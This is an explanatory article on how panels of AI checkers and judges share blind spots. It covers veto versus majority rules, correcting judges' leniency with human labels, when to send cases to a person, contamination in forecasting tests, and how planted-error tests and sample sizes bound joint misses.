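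The benefit of the veto depends on how often all the checkers miss the same post. Suppose each of the five checkers misses 10% of harmful posts. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same post once in 100,000 harmful posts (0.1⁵). Now suppose all five miss the same 2% of harmful posts, perhaps because those posts use slang that none of the checkers has learned. The rate of joint misses is then about 2%, roughly 2,000 times the rate if misses were independent. Each checker can still have an overall miss rate of 10% if it misses 8.2% of the other harmful posts.

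| Flags needed to act | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed, independent errors | Harmful posts missed, with the 2% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% | 2.00% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 2.02% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% | 2.47% |

With the blind spot, replacing the majority rule with a single veto reduces misses only from 2.47% to 2.00% but makes false alarms almost 200 times as common. Most of the remaining misses are posts that no system flags, so no rule for counting flags can catch them.

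The error correlation gives little warning in this example. It is only 0.18 between any two checkers' misses, lower than the average for Kohli's judges on any of his datasets. The five checkers would count as 2.9 effective votes, which looks good for a panel of language models.

Real false alarms probably overlap too. If all five checkers raised false alarms on the same posts, a rule that lets any one checker veto a post would flag only 5% of harmless posts. The builder should therefore measure the rule's false alarm rate directly instead of calculating it from each checker's rate.

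A single veto makes more sense when each checker examines a different requirement. Suppose one checks a recipe for allergens, another the cooking temperature and a third the storage advice. A recipe that fails any of these checks is unsafe, even if it passes the other two. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies a similar rule to scientific claims, rejecting a claim if even one critical condition is contradicted. The paper's mathematical justification assumes that the checks err independently and that wrongly supporting a claim is worse than wrongly rejecting it.

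When all the checkers answer the same question, the strength of a lone flag as evidence depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose 10% of posts are harmful, and one checker flags a post while the other four pass it. If all five err independently, the chance that the post is harmful is 0.02%. If the four that passed it are copies of one another, their passes count as one, and the chance is 17%. A filter that flags posts with more than a 5% chance of being harmful should pass the post in the first case and flag it in the second.

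### Common-cause failure

Engineers who build backup systems have the same problem when they multiply failure rates. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several components that were supposed to back each other up. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate.

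Reliability engineers often describe this risk with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable its backups. Each checker in the example misses 10% of harmful posts, and 2 of those 10 percentage points come from the blind spot, so the beta factor is 0.2. Multiplying 0.2 by the 10% miss rate gives a joint-miss rate of 2%. This estimate is usually much more accurate than the product of five miss rates, even if the beta factor is uncertain.

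Backups work well against physical wear, since parts tend to wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this benefit doesn't automatically extend to software, where failures come from design mistakes.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment.

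The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the students made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and all the shared faults in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so recruiting programmers from a second university didn't prevent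 shared mistakes. Choosing AI models from different companies likewise reduces them only slightly.

Knight and Leveson stress that they tested only one application, and that combining programs may still improve reliability. They object to calculating the improvement as if failures were independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, go further, arguing that experiments can't justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. A builder who claims a joint-miss rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore needs better evidence than five separate error rates.

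### Fourteen lenient judges

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found a large shared blind spot in AI judges. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, spending about 200 hours on the five that were added to an existing dataset.

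Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with exactly those rates would be right 90.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for one that accepted everything.

The strictest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. That makes it right just 81.5% of the time. But if a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, its mistakes cost about a quarter less than those of the judge with rates of 96% and 25%. Choosing the most accurate judge would be a mistake here. (All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be less lenient.)

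A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 judges objected caught 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. For every 1,000 pieces of feedback, that rule would reject about 23 of the 75 invalid ones and 42 of the 925 valid ones. It is better than a majority vote if accepting invalid feedback would do serious harm, but it still accepts more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback.

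Letting any single judge veto couldn't solve the problem either, because 26% of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges. If each judge independently caught 25% of the invalid feedback, only 1.8% would get past all of them.

Before repairs, 9.7% of the judgments in Jain and colleagues' study were missing or in the wrong format. This hardly affected the four-objection rule, since a missing verdict doesn't count as an objection. That is convenient for estimating how good a model is, but in a safety filter, a checker that crashes can't stop anything. A builder may prefer to rerun the check or send the case for review when a verdict is missing.

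### Correcting the count with human labels

The researchers also used human labels to correct for the judges' leniency. If a share g of a model's outputs is valid, the share that a judge accepts should be

g × acceptance rate for valid outputs + (1 − g) × acceptance rate for invalid outputs

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones, and it accepts 94% of a new model's outputs. The estimated share of the new model's outputs that are valid is then 90.5%, lower than the judge's 94% acceptance rate suggests. Because this judge accepts valid and invalid outputs at such similar rates, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in how many of the new model's outputs it accepts. If it had accepted 95%, the estimate would be 95.2%.

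Jain and colleagues jointly estimated the acceptance rates of 14 judges and the share of valid feedback from each of 14 models. With human labels for five models, the largest error in the estimated share for a sixth model was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-objection rule. Without any human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, worse than the other methods. The method therefore needed human labels for a few models, as well as the judges' agreement, to estimate how lenient the judges were.

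The 1.2-point figure is the error in a model's overall share of valid feedback, not the error rate for individual verdicts. A builder can use the correction to estimate that about 50 of every 1,000 accepted outputs are probably bad, but not to identify which ones. The correction also assumes that each judge is equally lenient toward every model's outputs.

### Why disagreement is a poor trigger by itself

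A common design sends a case to a person when the models disagree. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) uses disagreement and confidence to decide which cases to send, and Liu recommends trusting a unanimous panel and escalating a split one. On the MNLI questions, Kohli's panel was right 63.1% of the time when any judge dissented and 90.9% when none did. Reviewing every question with a dissent would have found about 90% of the panel's errors but required reviewing 68% of the questions.

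The trigger works less well when most of a panel's remaining mistakes are shared. In the example with the 2% blind spot, 81% of the harmful posts that get past the majority rule receive no flags, so reviewing split votes would never find them.

Gorbett and colleagues measure how many mistakes disagreement can expose when two checkers judge the same false claims:

share exposed = 1 − (rate at which both accept a false claim ÷ the better checker's error rate)

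When the checkers were probes of two models' internal activity, disagreement exposed on average only 39% to 43% of the better probe's mistakes. Disagreement was even less useful when the checkers were the models' direct answers, which leaned toward "yes". On three of the datasets, it exposed 1% to 16% of the better model's mistakes for the typical pair.

In Liu's results, how often models agreed on a wrong answer varied with the type of question. Four models never agreed on a wrong answer in 60 problems from the mathematics contest AIME, which have many possible wrong answers. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, they all chose the same wrong answer 14.3% of the time. A question such as "Is this post harmful?" has only one wrong answer, so all checkers that get it wrong give the same answer.

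Low confidence isn't a reliable trigger for these cases either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, the wrong answers that models from two companies shared had average confidence scores of about 0.85 and 0.78. All four models got six of the 46 questions in that comparison wrong.

Sending uncertain cases to another language model may save money without correcting many errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested systems in which Jev judged first and passed uncertain cases to a language model. The best system was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers used the right answers to choose the thresholds. This fits the language models' tendency to repeat Jev's errors.

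### Which cases need a person or other evidence

Cases in the review range should go to a person even if the models agree. If five models each forecast a 10% chance of harm, their agreement doesn't make that risk any smaller.

Contradictions are another useful trigger. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models accept both, they share an error that can be detected without labels. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the researchers found that this check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. It can't detect an error when the models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

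A builder with access to the models' internal activity can also rank the claims that both models accept by how likely they are to be false. Among the top-ranked 10%, between 31% and 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. The ranking was much less accurate on new kinds of data.

Some cases need another check even when every model passes them with confidence. Suppose a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, so the risk threshold is 0.1%, and 10% of cases are harmful. If the five checkers from the earlier example err independently, a case they all pass has about a 1 in 700,000 chance of being harmful. If they share the 2% blind spot, the chance is 0.29%, almost three times the threshold, so a unanimous pass is not enough to clear the case.

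The extra check should be unlikely to fail for the same reason as the models. For a post in unfamiliar slang, it could be a person who speaks it; for a used car, the manufacturer's recall database; and for a piece of code, a test that runs it. Asking a sixth model to read the same text is much less likely to help.

A human reviewer who reads the panel's explanation can also adopt its mistake. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* warns against assuming that a model's reasoning will improve a person's judgment, and suggests that confidence and patterns of disagreement may be more useful. The reviewer should therefore judge the original post before seeing the panel's reasons.

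## Testing the procedure for errors every member shares

A builder who has chosen the models, the aggregator and the thresholds still has to find out whether the whole procedure works, including on cases that every member might get wrong. The order of the steps matters, because adjusting the procedure after seeing the final test results spoils the test:

1. Choose the simple rivals that the procedure has to beat.
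2. Divide the labelled cases into a fitting part and a test part, keeping related questions together.
3. Remove test questions whose outcomes the models may have seen in training.
4. Fit the procedure on the first part, then freeze it.
5. Score it on the second part by kind of case, and again with each model family left out.
6. Plant errors and count how many get past every member.

### Choosing the rivals

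The procedure should beat the best single model, the plain average and a constant guess. A good constant guess is the base rate in earlier cases. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that always forecasting the correct base rate b gives an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). If 10% of posts are harmful, giving every post a 10% chance of being harmful scores 0.09, so a panel that scores 0.09 is no better than the guess. Even an uninformed constant guess can be hard to beat. In Douven's study, always guessing 50% beat each of the 15 models and also beat their average.

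The builder should use the fitting questions to pick the best single model to compare with the combination. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained five copies of a model on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed. A mixture that picked a copy at random for each answer scored 0.592 on a measure of how many problems it solved reliably. The copy that did best on the test problems scored 0.607, but the copy that had done best on a separate set of problems only tied with the mixture. Choosing the comparison copy after the test would have made the mixture look slightly worse than a single copy.

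### Why "some model is right" is the wrong target

Reports on panels often give the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%.

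A better aggregator is unlikely to reach 98.4%, because it would have to pick a correct model on every question where one exists, which often requires already knowing the answer. Fifteen models guessing at random would do just as well on this measure. Each question has four options, so the chance that all 15 guesses are wrong is 0.75¹⁵, or 1.3%, and at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (2025), which calculates a similar best case, stresses that it doesn't correspond to any system that someone could run.

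The majority vote was right much more often than the average model (74.6%) but less often than the four strongest. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Giving every model an equal vote also hurt, since the weakest was right only 57.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues conclude that no rule could recover the lost answers without labels, but the only rule they report testing is a majority vote.

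Luck also inflates the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) found that for one pair of models, this share could range from 95.2% to 98.0%, depending on which single answer from each model a benchmark kept.

Cakiroglu and colleagues measured how much of the gain from choosing the best copy for each problem is luck. Each of their five copies answered 240 problems 16 times. Compared with the best single copy, choosing this way seemed to raise the share of problems solved at least 10% of the time by 11.3 percentage points. The researchers then shuffled the answers among the copies within each problem, which removes any real difference between the copies. The apparent gain was still 9.6 points on average.

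Choosing each problem's copy using half of its answers and scoring it on the other half cut the gain to 2.0 points. A builder can do the same to estimate more realistically how much choosing between models could add.

### Keeping related questions together

Many test questions can depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that had to forecast US politics in 2025 before the 2024 presidential election. Suppose 40 questions are about policies that will happen only if one party wins, and each party has a 50% chance. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. One who says 90% every time scores 0.01 if that party wins and 0.81 if it loses. The second forecaster has a worse expected score, 0.41, but a 50% chance of scoring far better than the first.

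If 20 of those questions are in the fitting part and 20 are in the test part, a fitted aggregator may give the lucky forecaster most of the weight, and the test results will seem to confirm that choice. If all 40 are in the same part, the other part provides a separate check. The same applies to several questions about one news article, or to reworded versions of one harmful post.

Even after a careful split, questions about the same election still depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own forecasting date. A forecaster who bets heavily on single events is unlikely to be lucky in every period.

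### Removing questions whose answers the models have seen

If a model's training data includes an outcome, the model can reproduce it instead of forecasting it. This contamination makes a panel look better at forecasting than it is. It can also hide a shared blind spot, because the models may all take the right answer from their training data when they would all have made the same mistake in a real forecast.

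Douven compared the average forecast of ten larger models with that of five small ones. On the original 208 questions, the small models' Brier score was 35.8% worse (0.345 compared with 0.254). On the 94 clean questions, which no model could have memorized, it was only 8.9% worse (0.340 compared with 0.312). The gap shrank because the larger models did much worse on the clean questions, while the small models did about as well as before.

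Individual rankings changed too. Claude Opus fell from second to ninth, and the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Someone who picked a panel using the older questions could easily have chosen the wrong models.

Contamination may not explain the whole change. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training data ended. Four still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, although they couldn't have memorized the answers to either. Training gives models more information about the period just before their data ends, and that information goes out of date. Most of Douven's larger models had more recent training data than the smaller ones, so they may have had a legitimate advantage on the older questions.

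To separate the two effects, Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden drop in accuracy at the date the training data ends, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Another way is to compare the model with a similar one that couldn't have seen the outcomes.

Even a vague memory of the outcome can distort a test. Suppose a model with no such memory would give 40% to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If vaguely remembering a news story moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement that perfect memory would bring.

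The safest test is to save the panel's forecasts on open questions and wait for the outcomes. If that takes too long, the builder can use questions that resolved after every model was released. Release dates are a more reliable cutoff than the published end dates of the models' training data. Models that search the web can still pick up later information, even when the search is restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology still featured prominently, probably because the search engine's ranking reflected later events.

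The choice of questions can also give answers away. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be settled by 2025 only if the answer was no.

### Leaving out families and scoring kinds of case

To see whether the procedure depends on one developer's models, the builder can remove each family in turn, refit any weights and score the rest. If the LLM aggregator belongs to the removed family, the builder should replace it too. If accuracy drops sharply without one family, an update from that developer could break the procedure. If accuracy doesn't change, the family's answers may add little.

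Company names are a rough guide to which models fail together. Zinner grouped models by their shared failures and compared the groups with the developers' families. The match scored 0.012, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce. In the Colombian study, Claude Opus's answers were more like Gemini's than Claude Sonnet's. The test is therefore worth repeating without each group of models whose errors correlate most, whoever made them.

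An overall score can also hide a bad result on one kind of case. About half of the 6,402 questions that Paleka and colleagues counted in ForecastBench came from a single database of armed conflicts, so a panel could do well on average while doing badly on elections. Brier scores can also mislead because rare events contribute little to them. In one of their examples, half the questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but says 50% for all the others scores 0.125. One who always says 5% for the rare events but cuts the error on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better score, about 0.10. The first forecaster may still be far more useful for a safety panel.

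Someone should also read the questions that every model missed. The Colombian study had five. On two, the right answer was "both" or "none", and models tended to choose a more specific option. One depended on a document that the researchers hadn't supplied, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed point of law. Only the first two clearly suggest a shared habit that might cause mistakes on other questions.

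### Planting errors

Real labelled cases may contain few examples of a suspected blind spot, so the builder can make some. *JuryProbe* took claims supported by reference texts and changed a number or a name in each. The researchers checked the altered claims and finalized the set before showing it to any judge. They dropped another type of alteration because it often produced awkward sentences, which could have given the error away. The test also included unaltered claims, since a panel that rejects everything would catch every planted error.

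Three small models judged the claims without any references. To see whether they missed the same errors, the researchers compared the share that all three accepted with the product of their individual miss rates:

| Altered detail | Claims | Accepted by all three | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 214 | 15.9% | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| Name | 286 | 3.1% | 0.17% | 18 |
| Attribute | 296 | 0.3% | 0.006% | 55 |

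The largest ratio comes from a single claim, while altered numbers have the smallest ratio but by far the most joint misses. A report should therefore give the rate as well as the ratio.

These figures leave out errors that GPT-4o failed to catch, including 86 of the 300 altered numbers. The researchers did this to exclude claims that were simply too hard, but it may also have removed errors that most language models share. With all 300 altered numbers included, the panel unanimously accepted about 20%. A panel of larger models unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the panel of small models.

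A planted-error test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. In another *JuryProbe* experiment, a panel passed the test on self-contradictory claims. When the researchers replaced a quarter of those claims with ones containing wrong numbers, a new test flagged the panel as risky in all ten trials. The builder should repeat the test whenever the mix of cases changes.

Errors can also enter through what the panel reads. Zinner (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, gave eight AI systems tasks that contained planted errors and asked them to find and repair the mistakes. In one condition, all eight received the same corrupted version of a task. In the other, each received a version drawn at random from the same pool. These were the results on 1,677 tasks:

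| | Random versions | Same version |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| All eight failed | 4.6% (77 tasks) | 7.0% (117 tasks) |

The average failure rate barely changed when all eight systems received the same corrupted version instead of one chosen at random for each, and the small difference could be chance. But the number of tasks that all eight failed rose by about half. As an extreme example of how this can happen, suppose half of the corrupted versions fool every system and the other half fool none. Each system then fails half the time either way. All eight fail together half the time when they receive the same version, but only about once in 256 tasks when each system's version is chosen separately.

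The study did not meet its own rule for success. The analysis weighted the types of task differently from the plan, and Zinner skipped a check that was supposed to come before data collection. The study would have failed that check. The comparisons in the table were also not part of the main planned analysis. The test was strict, because a system could give the right final answer and still fail if it didn't produce the repair in the required form. The result is only suggestive, but the design is useful for any panel whose members share documents. A builder can plant an error in the common summary, then in separate documents, and compare how often the whole panel fails.

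### How many harmful cases are enough

Suppose a panel reviews n harmful cases and at least one member catches each of them. If the true rate of joint misses is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a builder needs about 3,000 harmful cases without a joint miss. If there is one joint miss, the builder needs about 4,700 cases. When *JuryProbe* gave its small judges trusted references for the 190 false scientific claims, the judges no longer unanimously accepted any of them, but the true rate of unanimous acceptance could still be as high as 1.6%.

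Only harmful cases count toward n. If 2% of live posts are harmful, finding 3,000 harmful ones requires labelling about 150,000 posts. Planting errors takes less work, but the bound then applies only to errors like the planted ones. Three thousand rewordings of 30 posts are also much closer to 30 independent cases than to 3,000.

The bound also applies only to the average rate over the mix of cases in the test. If only 100 of the 3,000 posts use a certain dialect, the rate of joint misses in that dialect could be nearly 3%. Large blind spots take far fewer cases to find. In the earlier example of five checkers that all miss the same 2% of harmful posts, about 150 harmful posts give a 95% chance of finding at least one joint miss.

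### What a report should show

A report on the procedure should let readers check whether the panel's agreement means anything. It should include:

- every member's answer to every test question, saved before the members saw one another's answers
- the error correlation for each pair of models, and the number of joint misses out of the number of harmful cases
- how often a member dissented, how often the dissenter was right, and what reason it gave
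- how far the aggregator moved from the plain average on each question, and whether the move brought it closer to the right answer

The last item can distinguish aggregators with the same score. Suppose the plain average scores 0.155 on 200 forecasts, and two LLM aggregators each score 0.150. One typically moves the average by 2 percentage points and the other by 15. The first stays so close to the average that it may not be worth its cost. The second made many large changes whose gains and losses mostly canceled out, so it could do much better or much worse on the next 200 questions.
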